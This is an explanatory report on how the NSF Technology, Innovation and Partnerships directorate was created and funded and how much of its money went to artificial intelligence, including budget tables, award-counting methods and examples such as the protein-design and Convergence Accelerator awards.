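# The NSF Technology, Innovation and Partnerships Directorate's Spending on Artificial Intelligence

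## What the TIP directorate is and what Congress asked of it

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds basic research and education in science and engineering outside medicine, much of it at universities. Congress created it in 1950 and in recent years has given it about $9 billion a year.

NSF divides most of its research money among directorates, most of which cover a particular field, such as biology or engineering. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) is instead supposed to move research from any field toward products, companies and jobs. Artificial intelligence is one of ten technologies Congress told it to advance. Congress also gave TIP some duties concerning safety, ethics and social effects, but in looser terms than the economic aims.

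### Origins

Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, set up TIP in March 2022. It was NSF's first new directorate in more than 30 years, but NSF built it around programs it already ran, including research grants for small companies and a training course for scientists who want to start a company. The American Ceramic Society (2022) traced the idea to a group of senators who wanted more federal support for applied research. It also noted that TIP's mission stayed unclear for months because the House and the Senate had different plans for it.

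The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on August 9, 2022, set policy for NSF's new technology directorate. The directorate was one of the main reasons for the legislation, according to AIP's *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), although the Act is better known for its semiconductor subsidies.

TIP's planned share of NSF funding shrank during negotiations over the Act. An earlier bill, the Endless Frontier Act, would have given TIP about two-thirds of NSF's new money, while the final Act gave it about a quarter of NSF's total, according to *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate*, a paper by the Washington think tank ITIF. The paper blames university lobbying for the change. The drop was smaller than it looks, because the first fraction is of new money only and the second is of the whole budget.

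### Purposes and key technology areas

The provisions on TIP run from section 10381 to section 10399A of the Act, and they appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* as sections 19101 to 19120. Section 10382 gives the directorate its purposes:

- to support "use-inspired and translational research" (research with a practical use in view, and the work of turning results into something usable) and speed the use of federally funded research;
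- to strengthen US competitiveness by speeding up the development of key technologies;
- to enlarge the domestic workforce in those technologies and widen participation in it.

Section 10387 contains the initial list of key technology areas. In shortened form, they are:

1. artificial intelligence, including machine learning and autonomy
2. semiconductors and high-performance computing
3. quantum information science
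4. robotics and advanced manufacturing
5. disaster prevention and mitigation
6. advanced communications and immersive technology
7. biotechnology and medical technology
8. data management and cybersecurity
9. advanced energy and industrial efficiency
10. advanced materials

The categories overlap. A project that uses AI to design proteins could reasonably count as AI or as biotechnology, so any estimate of TIP's AI spending depends on how such projects are classified.

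The same section of the U.S. Code lists five national challenges that the technologies should help address: national security, industrial productivity, workforce skills, climate change, and unequal access to education and opportunity. NSF's director must review both lists every year and may change them, up to a maximum of ten technologies and five challenges. Section 10387(d) also lets the director make limited investments outside the key technology areas, so ITIF's reading that the Act restricts TIP's grants to those areas is slightly too strong.

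TIP has never had the money to cover all ten areas. In August 2024 it published an investment strategy for only four of them, according to *Citing limited budget, new NSF tech directorate prioritizes four areas* (Fortnam, 2024).

### Duties on safety, ethics and social effects

Section 10398 contains the broadest of these duties. It requires NSF's director to bring in experts on the social side of science and open formal channels for public input, so that TIP takes "ethical, legal, and societal considerations" into account in choosing key technology areas, in making awards and at every stage of a funded project. The director has a great deal of discretion, because both steps are required only "as appropriate" and the section sets no deadline, budget or reporting requirement.

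Section 10383(4)(B) more concretely directs TIP to work with other NSF directorates on questions that could affect the design, safety, security or deployment of key technologies, or their social and ethical consequences. It specifically mentions effects on domestic jobs. The provision directs TIP to fund studies, subject to available money, but does not set a standard that each TIP award must meet. Section 10383(7) adds research on the social, behavioral and economic causes and consequences of innovation, but only where it "could enable advances" in the key areas and challenges.

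Some smaller provisions also bear on the subject:

- Section 10384 requires TIP to include a worker perspective, through labor organizations and training organizations.
- Section 10386 creates an advisory committee of at least ten people. Knowledge of the social dimensions of technology is among the relevant kinds of expertise, and civil society groups are among the possible sources of members. The only fixed minimums, however, are three members from the private sector and one expert in national security and economic competitiveness.
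- Section 10390 requires applicants for test-bed awards to explain how they will prevent the "inappropriate use" of results, data and intellectual property. The wording fits theft of research at least as well as harmful uses of AI.

Congress was firmer about evaluating the economic mission. Under section 10399A, NSF must commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to evaluate TIP in 2028, after six years of operation. The Academies are to judge TIP against the purposes in section 10382 and recommend funding levels. The evaluation must cover TIP's effect on the five challenges, including unequal access and climate change, but it need not cover the ethical duties in section 10398. TIP could therefore neglect those duties and still do well in its only mandatory outside review.

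### The main programs

The table describes TIP's main programs and gives the amounts in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The request column shows what the President asks Congress to provide, and the current plan column shows what NSF intends to spend after Congress has acted. Neither column shows actual spending. NSF warns against adding up the program lines.

| Program | What it does | Fiscal 2025 current plan ($ million) | Fiscal 2027 request ($ million) |
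|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR/STTR | Gives research money to small companies without taking shares in them. | 251.78 | 108.47 or 150.47 |
| I-Corps | Trains researchers to turn laboratory discoveries into startups. | 50.00 | 14.10 |
| Convergence Accelerator | Funds teams in themed groups, called tracks, to turn research into usable products. | no separate line | no separate line |
| NSF Engines | Funds coalitions that build a technology industry in one region. | 24.35 | 13.90 |
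| ExLENT | Supports hands-on training for jobs in emerging technologies. | 21.40 | none |
| Entrepreneurial Fellows | Gives researchers money and laboratory access to develop a product. | 4.64 | 4.12 |
| AI-Ready America | Would teach practical AI skills to individuals, communities and businesses. | none | 25.00 |
| Test beds | Would give researchers secure, realistic settings in which to try out new technology. | none | 50.00 |
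| Tech Labs | Would fund full-time teams that work toward technical milestones. | none | 50.00 |
| Tech Accelerators | Would fund organizations that invest in teams within one technology area. | none | 50.00 |

SBIR/STTR has two figures for fiscal 2027 because NSF's tables give different amounts. The lower one is probably right. It matches the percentage cut that NSF reports, and a third table lists the two small-business programs at $106.32 million before operating costs. On either figure, SBIR/STTR remains TIP's largest program. It made up about 41 percent of the directorate's fiscal 2025 plan, and companies from across the technologies apply to it, so what TIP funds depends heavily on what small firms propose.

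Of TIP's programs, NSF Engines has the widest gap between its goals and its funding. Each of the first winners received an initial $15 million and could receive up to $160 million over ten years. Funding nine Engines in full would cost $1.44 billion, an average of $144 million a year, but the fiscal 2025 plan allots the program $24.35 million. NSF has since chosen 12 more Engines.

### TIP and the computer science directorate

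TIP accounts for only part of NSF's AI spending. The largest part comes from the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which funds research on algorithms, computing systems, robotics and cybersecurity. CISE says its key investments include the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-led centers, and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. Other directorates also fund AI research, and the mathematics and physical sciences directorate helps fund the institutes.

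NSF's AI total in the fiscal 2025 current plan was $965.18 million, well above TIP's entire budget of $617.9 million for all technologies.

In principle, CISE supports the underlying research, and TIP helps develop the results until companies or other agencies will adopt them. The Act supports this division but doesn't define it precisely. Section 10385 makes TIP's head responsible for avoiding substantial and unnecessary duplication of other NSF work, and bars any other directorate from reporting to that person. TIP can therefore propose joint projects with CISE, including projects on AI safety, but has no authority over CISE's research agenda.

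### The money Congress authorized and the money TIP received

In US budgeting, an authorization permits funding and an appropriation provides it. Congress has appropriated far less for TIP than it authorized. The Act authorized $20 billion for the directorate over fiscal 2023 to 2027, out of $81 billion for NSF, according to NSF's *About the "CHIPS and Science Act"*. Of TIP's $20 billion, $6.5 billion was for NSF Engines and a related program, Translation Accelerators.

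Congress authorized $3.55 billion for fiscal 2025. The current plan was $617.9 million, about 17 percent of that and the same as the fiscal 2024 plan.

The think tank ITIF puts TIP's total funding at $2.1 billion, about a tenth of the $20 billion Congress authorized over five years. ITIF's headline figure of "just $410 million" understates TIP's resources because it covers only supplemental money and excludes NSF's regular funds. Even so, the larger total supports ITIF's broader complaint that Congress has funded TIP far below the authorized level.

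Congress generally funds NSF through large accounts, and TIP shares the main research account with the other research directorates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Lawmakers can add instructions for particular programs, but a bigger TIP budget usually requires a bigger account or a smaller share for another directorate.

The Trump administration has asked for much less. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* included $350 million for TIP, a cut of 43 percent, and the fiscal 2027 request repeated the figure. Most of NSF faces deeper cuts. The fiscal 2027 request would cut CISE by 63 percent and engineering by 75 percent, so TIP's share of the main research account would rise from about 7 percent to about 10 percent. The Congressional Research Service lists TIP, AI and quantum science as the three activities the administration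 gave priority in fiscal 2026, though for TIP this meant only a smaller cut.

The administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. When NSF published its next request in April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, it still listed the fiscal 2026 amounts for its directorates, including TIP, as "TBD". The overall appropriation was large enough for TIP to stay near $618 million, but did not guarantee it.

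Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriation by September 2026. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, identified December as the appropriators' next chance to act. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, argues that the appropriations committees kept defending the agency while its standing in the executive branch collapsed, and the fiscal 2026 outcome fits that account. He also criticizes authorization laws that gave NSF new obligations without the money to meet them. TIP is a clear example, and its five-year authorization runs only through fiscal 2027.

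### Staff, structure and leadership in 2026

According to ITIF, TIP had also lost 45 percent of its workforce through resignations, early retirements and other cuts, and a hiring freeze prevented replacements.

The fiscal 2027 request would keep the TIP directorate but close the one for social, behavioral and economic sciences, moving some of its grants and its remaining staff elsewhere in NSF. That would remove an obvious partner for the studies of social consequences that section 10383 calls for.

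In September 2026 Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, announced that the agency would consolidate its funding opportunities by purpose: discovery, translation, infrastructure and the training of scientists. In the memo *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) described translational programs as a way to remove barriers between discovery and application, with industry sharing the cost where appropriate. This is close to the mission that Congress gave TIP. He also promoted X-Labs, time-limited organizations with a defined technical goal, which resemble the Tech Labs in TIP's budget request.

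It is uncertain who will carry out these plans. The Act places the main duties, including the ethical ones, on NSF's director, who also appoints the head of TIP. NSF has had no confirmed director since Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. President Trump announced Jim O'Neill as his nominee in February 2026, and a Senate committee scheduled a vote for November 18. Two days before that date, the committee's chair was still undecided, according to *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026). Stone, the acting director, plans to leave at the end of December. According to a staff memo reported in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026), NSF's leaders will work with the White House to find another acting director if the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by January 1.

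## How much of TIP's money went to AI

TIP planned to spend about $72 million on AI in fiscal 2024, or roughly 12 percent of its budget. The figure comes from the AI budget table in NSF's yearly budget request to Congress. The true amount could be about twice as high, because NSF does not make clear whether the table includes research awards to small companies.

In 2024 the TIP Investment Explorer, a public database of TIP awards, listed a much larger amount, about $711 million, under what is almost certainly its AI heading. That total includes the full value of multiyear awards, so it is not a yearly budget.

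Other parts of the government have similar problems. SCSP (2024), a Washington think tank, traced five years of federal AI research funding and complained that agencies lack standardized, timely and accurate reporting. It added that irregular budget cycles make spending on individual programs especially hard to follow.

### The AI budget table

The table below compares TIP's AI line in the requests for fiscal 2023, 2025 and 2026 with TIP's total budget, in millions of dollars.

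| Fiscal year | Type of figure | TIP's AI line | TIP's total | AI share of TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | actual, restated | 86.79 | TIP did not exist | n/a |
| 2023 | request | 101.55 | 880 | 11.5% |
| 2023 | base plan | 78.09 | 664.15 | 11.8% |
| 2024 | current plan | 72.23 | 617.90 | 11.7% |
| 2025 | request | 104.62 | 900.00 | 11.6% |
| 2026 | request | 72.23 | 350.00 | 20.6% |

Only the first row shows actual spending, which predates TIP. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter in the fiscal 2023 request lists 2021 money under TIP so that readers can compare years. The money presumably belonged to programs that NSF later moved into the directorate.

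For the years after TIP's creation, the two plans are the best guide to spending. The base plan is the version of the fiscal 2023 plan that NSF used as a baseline in its 2025 request. NSF's *Research Infrastructure (RI) Funding, by Account and Activity* gives the TIP totals for both plans. Requests can greatly overstate spending. The 2023 plan for AI was 23 percent below the request, about the same shortfall as in TIP's total budget.

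AI's share stayed between 11.5 and 11.8 percent in every row from 2023 to 2025, although TIP's total ranged from $618 million to $900 million. TIP may have kept a steady mix of programs. NSF may also have estimated the AI line as a proportion of the directorate's budget, at least in the requests, which it prepared before choosing most of the awards. The AI chapters do not explain how NSF arrived at the AI figures.

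AI's share of TIP's budget jumped to 20.6 percent in the 2026 request because the administration proposed cutting TIP's total while keeping its AI funding flat. Congress rejected most of the cuts to NSF, so the 20.6 percent describes the proposal rather than actual spending.

In the same request, the administration proposed keeping TIP's quantum funding at $27.05 million while cutting biotechnology by 25 percent, advanced manufacturing by 22 percent and advanced wireless by 26 percent, according to NSF's summary tables. Clean energy would fall from $49.09 million to zero. The biotechnology cut is odd because NSF's *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP)* chapter lists biotechnology with AI and quantum science as an example of TIP's strategic investments.

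TIP accounted for about 11 percent of NSF's AI funding in both the 2024 plan and the fiscal 2026 request. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter in the request puts the agency's total at $635.65 million in the plan and $655.23 million in the request. CISE's share was 54 percent in the plan and 43 percent in the request. The request would have reduced CISE's AI funding and more than doubled the biology directorate's.

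These amounts use a broad definition of AI, which in the 2026 chapter includes robotics, computer chips, education and computing infrastructure as well as research on AI methods. According to a footnote, the funding also "may have overlap with other topics and programs." NSF can therefore count the same dollar under both AI and biotechnology, so adding TIP's technology lines together would overstate its budget for them.

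### Fiscal 2025 to 2027

TIP's AI spending is harder to track after the 2024 plan. The fiscal 2026 request left the 2025 column blank. The summary table in the fiscal 2027 request fills in 2025, but only for NSF as a whole, with $965.18 million in the 2025 plan and $655.23 million requested for 2027.

The 2025 total is 52 percent higher than the 2024 plan, in a year when NSF's overall appropriation fell slightly. In that summary, NSF gives no reason for the increase. It may have moved a lot of money into AI, or it may have started counting more of its existing work as AI.

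TIP's share of the increase is uncertain. If AI remained 11.7 percent of TIP's budget, the directorate planned to spend about $72 million on it again in 2025. If TIP instead kept its 11 percent share of NSF's AI total, it planned to spend between $106 million and $110 million.

NSF requested exactly the same total for AI for 2027 as for 2026. Its requests for quantum science and biotechnology were also unchanged, which suggests that NSF carried the numbers over. TIP's part of the AI total may therefore be $72.23 million again, or 20.6 percent of the $350 million requested for the directorate.

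There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the 2026 request included $15 million for AI in the social science directorate, which NSF would close in 2027, so at least one line has probably changed. Second, TIP's request includes $75 million for AI-Ready America and the new test beds, which would exceed $72.23 million on its own if NSF counted both programs entirely as AI.

### The TIP Investment Explorer

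The Explorer draws individual awards from NSF's public award database, and software assigns each one to one or more of the ten key technology areas. According to NSF's user guide, the software uses machine learning and divides the ten areas into 47 narrower topics. The AI area has four topics: machine learning, other AI, training data for machine learning, and autonomy.

The guide gives no error rate for the software and does not explain how central AI must be to a project for it to receive the label. Applicants have good reason to mention AI, and a classifier that works from public award descriptions could give too much weight to a passing reference.

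For each area, the Explorer adds up the awards' "Total Intended Award Amount", the full sum NSF expects to pay over the life of an award. A copy of the map that NSF published in 2024 shows 3,640 awards. The first row contains 969 of them, worth $710.8 million.

The rows in that copy have no labels, but the first is almost certainly AI. NSF's *TIP Investment Explorer* home page numbers the ten areas and lists AI first. The row sizes also fit that order. The third row is by far the smallest, with 52 awards, and the third area is quantum science, which is also much smaller than the other area in the user guide's examples.

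On that reading, about 27 percent of the awards had an AI label. AI ranked first by value and second by number of awards, behind the seventh row, which would be biotechnology. The figures are two years old and NSF updates the database daily, so the current total will be different.

The map's eleven rows add up to 5,799 entries, or about 1.6 for each award. The eleventh row, with 191 awards, probably holds the capacity-building programs that NSF does not assign to any technology. The user guide illustrates the overlap with advanced computing, which has 264 awards, and quantum science, which has 34. Together they contain only 285 different awards, so 13 appear in both.

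This double counting should not inflate the AI row, since an award should appear there only once, but it does inflate totals across areas. The dollar amounts in the eleven rows add up to $4.24 billion, about twice what ITIF gives as TIP's total funding. Conor Gowder, who reviewed the map for the innovation policy organization SSTI when it came out, warned readers about the double counting and against treating the dollar amounts as a budget.

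Adding totals across years can cause a similar mistake. The Explorer lets users select awards by the year they started or by every year they were active. An award that runs from October 2025 to April 2027 is active in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, so adding the active-award totals for those two years counts its full value twice. Selecting by start year is safer for comparing new commitments.

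Users of NSF's tool can now look at narrower topics within AI, and the version that NSF (2026) released on October 30 explains how its Impacts page treats awards with several labels. But that page covers a different set of awards. A March 2026 copy of it shows $2.3 billion for 8,669 small-business and I-Corps awards going back to fiscal 2012, ten years before TIP existed.

### Why the two counts differ

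Most of the gap probably exists because the two sources cover different periods. The budget table covers one year, while the Explorer counts the full value of every award active during its period, including money from earlier years and money NSF has yet to pay. The $710.8 million in the AI row is more than TIP's entire 2024 budget and nearly five times what the directorate planned to spend on AI in 2023 and 2024 combined.

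The two sources also cover different spending. The 2024 map includes awards that NSF made before it created TIP, if the programs later moved to TIP and the awards were still active in fiscal 2022. It excludes workshops and pilot activities. NSF's *TIP launches investment visualization and search capability* adds that the database leaves out money TIP passes to other NSF directorates. If TIP helped pay for an AI program run by CISE, that money could appear in the budget table but not in the Explorer.

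Neither source separates projects that study AI itself, for example by developing a new learning method or testing a model's reliability, from projects that use AI to make a chemical or diagnose a disease. A large AI total is therefore weak evidence of how much research TIP funded on AI systems themselves. The budget chapters also treat some Convergence Accelerator tracks as AI although they are mainly about other subjects, such as food security.

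### One protein-design award under both methods

The amount counted for TIP's protein design program depends on whether one uses the funding announced or the funding awarded. NSF announced a three-year, $40 million funding opportunity to help companies and universities put AI-based protein design into practical use. In August 2025, it awarded nearly $32 million to five teams.

Arzeda, a Seattle company that designs proteins, leads one of the teams. Its award is nearly $6.3 million, according to SynBioBeta's *Arzeda to Lead Major NSF-Funded Initiative Advancing Cell-Free Manufacturing Through AI-Designed Enzymes* (2025). Arzeda will use AI to design enzymes that make acrylates, which are used in paint and plexiglass. Much of the work is chemistry. The award's entry in the database, NSF's *AI-designed Enzymes using Non-natural Cofactors*, describes tests in small bioreactors and a goal of more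 than 90 percent yield at industrial scale.

In the Explorer, the calculation would go as follows:

1. If the software gives the award an AI label, the full $6.3 million goes into the AI total.
2. If it also gives the award a biotechnology label, the same $6.3 million goes into that total too.
3. The two areas together then show $12.6 million, although NSF has committed only $6.3 million.

The award's effect on the budget table depends on when NSF commits the money. If the award lasts three years and NSF funds it in equal yearly parts, it adds $2.1 million to each year. If NSF commits everything at the start, the award adds all $6.3 million to the first year. NSF must also decide whether to count the award as AI, biotechnology or both, and the footnote on overlap permits any of these.

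Reclassifying one award would have little effect on TIP's reported AI spending, but reclassifying the whole program would change it noticeably, even if NSF funded the same research. The program's full $32 million equals 44 percent of TIP's AI line in the 2024 plan. Spread over three years, it would be about 15 percent of that line each year.

The five projects also differ in how close they are to AI research. Koliber Biosciences is developing AI tools to choose and improve the proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Arzeda and the University of California, Santa Barbara, mainly apply AI to enzyme design. NSF's short description of Purdue University's project, on bacteria that produce recyclable plastics, does not mention AI. Software that classified projects using only these descriptions might leave Purdue's out, while a budget officer who classified the whole program as AI would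 include it.

Some of the money also pays for training. UC Davis is a partner in two of the projects and expects about $1 million over three years. Part of its work with Arzeda is to expand a hands-on protein design course for students. Under either method, the AI total could include this training as well as the laboratory work.

### Whether the budget table includes small-business awards

The main uncertainty in TIP's AI line concerns SBIR/STTR, the directorate's largest program. No available NSF document settles whether the line includes them.

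In the AI chapter of its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF lists SBIR/STTR, NSF Engines and I-Corps among the programs through which it will advance applied AI research. But the chapter does not assign any dollars to them, and the corresponding chapter for fiscal 2023 does not mention SBIR/STTR.

If 27 percent of the roughly $252 million planned for SBIR/STTR in fiscal 2025 went to AI, the same as AI's share of awards in the Explorer, that would be about $67 million. Only about $5 million of the $72 million AI line would be left for all other TIP programs. NSF may therefore exclude at least some small-business awards from the line, or define AI more narrowly in the budget table than the Explorer's software does.

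If the table excludes SBIR/STTR completely and the 27 percent is about right, TIP's yearly AI spending was closer to $140 million, or 23 percent of its budget. This estimate is rough because the Explorer's share covers all TIP programs and counts awards instead of dollars.

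## Which companies, research teams and training programs received the AI money

Small companies received much of TIP's AI money, in grants that rarely exceed $1.25 million. University-led teams and regional coalitions won larger awards, but NSF has rarely said how much of that money paid for AI. Several of TIP's newest AI programs, including its test beds and Tech Labs, appear in the budget requests only as plans.

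### How a company gets a small-business award

SBIR and STTR work in nearly the same way, but an STTR company must share its award with a nonprofit research institution. Federal agencies with large outside research budgets must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for SBIR and 0.45 percent for STTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Because the amount depends on NSF's research budget as a whole, TIP has limited control over the size of its largest program.

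Under the rules that NSF issued in 2026, a company goes through these steps:

1. It sends NSF a project pitch. If the idea fits the program, NSF invites a full proposal.
2. It can win a Phase I award of up to $305,000 for 6 to 18 months of research.
3. It can then apply for a Phase II award of up to $1.25 million, usually for two years. Only companies with an NSF Phase I award are eligible.
4. During Phase II it can ask for a supplement of $50,000 to $500,000 to match money from investors or customers.

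Reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific merit, its benefits to society and its commercial potential. NSF expects to make about 340 awards a year from a budget of $210 million. If every company received the maximum, the 90 Phase II awards would take more than half of the money.

Under the 2026 rules, Phase II companies can also receive "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million. The law caps these awards at 0.5 percent of an agency's SBIR funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. For NSF that would be about $1 million a year, so the agency appears unable to make a $30 million award.

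NSF divides AI into subtopics but does not tell companies which technologies to develop. A copy of its AI topic page on Granted AI, a grant-search site, lists eight subtopics, including computer vision, conversational AI, AI hardware, trustworthy AI and a catch-all for "other novel technologies". The list helps companies describe their work and does not appear to reserve money for any subtopic.

### How many AI companies NSF funded

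In 2025, NSF's *Expanding the Frontiers of AI* reported 389 active SBIR/STTR awards that "support AI applications", worth $197.1 million in total. The average award was about $507,000, which suggests a mix of Phase I and Phase II awards. Spread over two years, the length of a typical Phase II award, the total is about $99 million a year, well above the $67 million a year implied by AI's share of all TIP awards. Both annual figures are rough.

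A newer fact sheet, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, lists more than $200 million "in 2025 funding" for about 400 "AI-focused startups". These are unlikely to be one year's new awards, because NSF planned to spend only about $252 million on SBIR/STTR in fiscal 2025, and the program has typically funded roughly 400 companies a year across all technologies, according to NSF's *Portfolio*. The newer figures are probably an updated total for active awards, including money from earlier years. NSF also changed its description from awards that support AI applications to startups that focus on AI, which is a stronger claim.

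It can be hard to say whether a company belongs in the count. Granted AI's entry on the AI program features Grain Weevil, a robot maker that NSF has funded, but does not identify the grant as an AI award. TIP's AI category includes autonomy, so a robot that steers itself could count as AI, robotics or both.

### The lapse in 2025 and 2026

Congress let the authority for SBIR and STTR expire on September 30, 2025. *Small Business R&D Programs Lapse* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Senate Republicans blocked a short extension the House had passed. Senator Joni Ernst wanted changes first, including a lifetime limit of $75 million per company, aimed at "SBIR mills" that win many grants and produce little. Her evidence came mainly from the Defense Department. NSF advertises no more than $2 million per company in ordinary awards, so the limit would have made little difference there.

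During the lapse, agencies could keep paying for existing awards but could not make new ones. Senator Ed Markey warned that about 280 companies would lose their NSF contracts. That number, from a 2022 survey, probably overstated the immediate harm because existing awards could continue. Companies waiting for a first award or hoping to move from Phase I to Phase II faced a greater problem.

President Trump signed a law on April 13, 2026, that restored the programs through September 2031. It also requires agencies to reject companies with certain security risks, including some ties to listed Chinese military companies.

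NSF's pitch process was still on hold in mid-April, according to Coughter (2026), writing for SSTI. In May, NSF relaunched the programs with $250 million, including $40 million for a new pilot on scientific instruments. The remaining $210 million was for the general competition, where most AI companies would apply. The first deadline for full proposals was July 27, almost ten months after the lapse began.

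Companies that began Phase I in November 2023 would normally have had to apply for Phase II by November 2025, during the lapse, but NSF extended their deadline to November 4, 2026, according to Granted AI. The new awards may be less secure, because NSF warns that they may include terms allowing "termination for convenience".

### What the claimed results mean

NSF reports that companies with SBIR/STTR awards raised $35.1 billion in follow-on funding and created 44,463 jobs. These figures cover awards in all fields from fiscal 2012 to 2024, not just AI.

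These figures also do not show what the grants caused. NSF chooses companies partly for their commercial potential, and some of them would have raised money without a grant. The total includes money from other federal sources and money companies raised while their NSF projects were still under way. A few very successful companies could account for much of it.

When it relaunched the programs, NSF said it had invested more than $2 billion in over 1,600 companies between fiscal 2016 and 2025, and that they had gone on to raise nearly $36 billion from private investors. That is about $18 for each dollar of grants, but it is not a return on the grants. Comparing the funded companies with similar applicants that NSF narrowly rejected would give better evidence of the grants' effect, but NSF's totals include no such comparison.

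### The Convergence Accelerator's AI tracks

The Convergence Accelerator supports teams for about three years, in two phases separate from those of SBIR/STTR. In the first phase, teams receive up to $1 million to build a proof of concept, and they take a course on product design and pitching. NSF then chooses some of them for a second phase, which lasts two years.

NSF started the program in 2019, before it created TIP. One of the first two tracks was AI and the Future of Work. NSF gave $39 million to 43 teams across both tracks, and a year later it gave more than $28 million to nine teams.

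The track most clearly about AI, AI-Driven Innovation via Data and Model Sharing, began in September 2020 with 18 projects. Many of them dealt with the same problem: AI systems need large amounts of data, but privacy rules, incompatible formats and technical barriers often keep organizations from sharing it. Baru, Pozmantier and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling AI innovation via data and model sharing*, described several approaches:

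- A University of Iowa team was building a system in which AI models travel between hospitals and train on each hospital's data, so that the hospitals do not have to pool patient records.
- A Princeton team was developing a common format for describing models, which would let neuroscientists and machine learning researchers exchange them.
- A Rutgers team was trying to disguise the faces of people using American Sign Language in videos without losing the facial expressions that carry meaning.

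None of these three projects reached the second phase. In 2021 NSF selected six other projects from the track, which covered local power grids, wildfire, biological threats, polymers, groundwater and livestock disease. It announced $50 million for these six and four quantum teams. If all ten teams received equal amounts, the six AI teams got about $30 million. NSF did not select any of the three projects that dealt mainly with hospital data or medical images, although privacy is an especially serious obstacle in medicine.

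NSF later broadened its idea of an AI track. In the AI chapter of its fiscal 2023 request, NSF said it would "emphasize AI" through themes on assistive technology for people with disabilities, sustainable materials, and food and nutrition security. AI could help with all three, but none is mainly about AI.

The connection to AI is even weaker for the tracks that NSF opened in 2023, on water, chemical sensing and bio-inspired design. NSF said the water track aimed to solve problems of water quality, quantity and equity, and listed computing as one of many relevant fields. It wanted the sensing teams to develop small, energy-efficient sensors. The bio-inspired track alone received nearly $10 million for 15 teams, according to NSF's *What's hot in science and engineering* (2024). Counting whole tracks like these as AI would greatly overstate how much AI research the program supported.

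### Computing the Biome

Computing the Biome, led by Vanderbilt University, was one of the six AI projects that reached the second phase. It aimed to detect and predict biological threats continuously, beginning with mosquito-borne diseases such as West Nile virus in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The team planned to combine local weather data with automated identification of mosquitoes and genetic identification of viruses and microbes. AI systems would use these data to predict where disease risk was high.

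NSF's database lists a first award of $923,999 and labels it as AI with 100 percent confidence. Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *$5 million award boosts disease projection collaboration* reported $5 million over two years for the second phase. Pandemic PACT, a database of infectious disease research funding, lists $2,583,774 for the same phase. That is about half the reported amount and may be the first of two payments.

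Microsoft, a partner from the beginning, supplied sensors, species-recognition software and predictive models, while Vanderbilt managed the project and worked on open-source data platforms and AI algorithms. The project used Premonition, a Microsoft system that combines robotic sensors with genetic analysis to look for disease threats. Premonition grew out of joint research by Vanderbilt and Microsoft, funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *Two sweeping public health projects awarded NSF Convergence grants* described the NSF project as "the academic side" of that effort, which had begun five years before.

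The project therefore differs from the usual case, in which a university invents something and transfers it to a company. Microsoft has offered Premonition to selected partners through an early-access program, but the system existed before the NSF award, so the offer is not evidence that Microsoft adopted the work the grant paid for. It is also uncertain how much of that work Microsoft would have done without NSF. Public money was probably most justified for the open-source part, which other researchers could use and a company had less reason to fund.

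### Regional Engines, protein design and planned laboratories

NSF says that seven of the first ten NSF Engines "involve a significant focus on AI", but it does not define "significant" or say how much of their money goes to AI. The ten Engines had $150 million in initial funding, but NSF's fiscal 2027 request counts only nine, with $135 million over two years. One Engine has apparently left the program, which would leave six or seven that focus on AI.

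NSF also reports that companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments have promised more than $1.5 billion in matching support to the nine Engines. That total covers all of the Engines' technologies, and NSF does not separate out the share for AI.

AI is more central to the five protein-design awards, which were also much larger than small-business grants. Arzeda's award was about five times the maximum for a Phase II small-business grant.

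AIwire's *NSF Unveils Vision for AI to Transform Science and Engineering* (2025) described the protein awards as the first stage of a wider effort to use AI in discovery, testing and deployment. Much of what NSF has proposed for the later stages is still only a plan in its budget requests. TIP runs the two funded programs in the table and would help lead the others.

| Program | Stage in NSF's announcements and requests | Amount, all technologies |
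|---|---|---|
| First NSF Engines | awarded | $135 million over two years for nine Engines |
| Protein design | awarded | nearly $32 million for five teams |
| Programmable cloud laboratories | planned for fiscal 2026 | no separate amount |
| AI test beds | planned for fiscal 2026 and 2027 | $50 million requested for test beds in fiscal 2027 |
| Tech Labs | planned for fiscal 2027 | $50 million requested |

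The test beds come closest to research on AI itself, because researchers would use them to design and evaluate AI. Programmable cloud laboratories would automate experiments in other sciences. A Tech Labs team could work on AI or on an unrelated technology.

### Training programs

ExLENT (Experiential Learning for Emerging and Novel Technologies) is open to people with or without a science background. NSF lists it among its AI workforce programs but does not give an amount for AI. The program also covers other technologies, so the AI portion was less than the $21.40 million it had in the fiscal 2025 plan.

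The administration appears to have wanted to end ExLENT by fiscal 2026. In its request for that year, NSF proposed cutting TIP's education spending from $24.12 million to $4.12 million. For fiscal 2027, it requested the same $4.12 million for the Entrepreneurial Fellows and nothing for ExLENT.

ExLENT prepares people for technical jobs, while AI-Ready America is for anyone who could use AI, including small businesses and local governments. Participants would get practical help with AI tools, along with training, internships and project work. TIP leads the program with NSF's computer science and education directorates, the Labor and Agriculture departments, and the Small Business Administration. NSF's *AI-Ready America* describes three kinds of award:

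- State and territory hubs would receive $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth year, to coordinate training and give hands-on help.
- One national organization would receive up to $3 million a year for up to five years to coordinate the hubs.
- Separate competitions would each distribute $5 million to $10 million to groups that try out or expand ways of teaching people to use AI.

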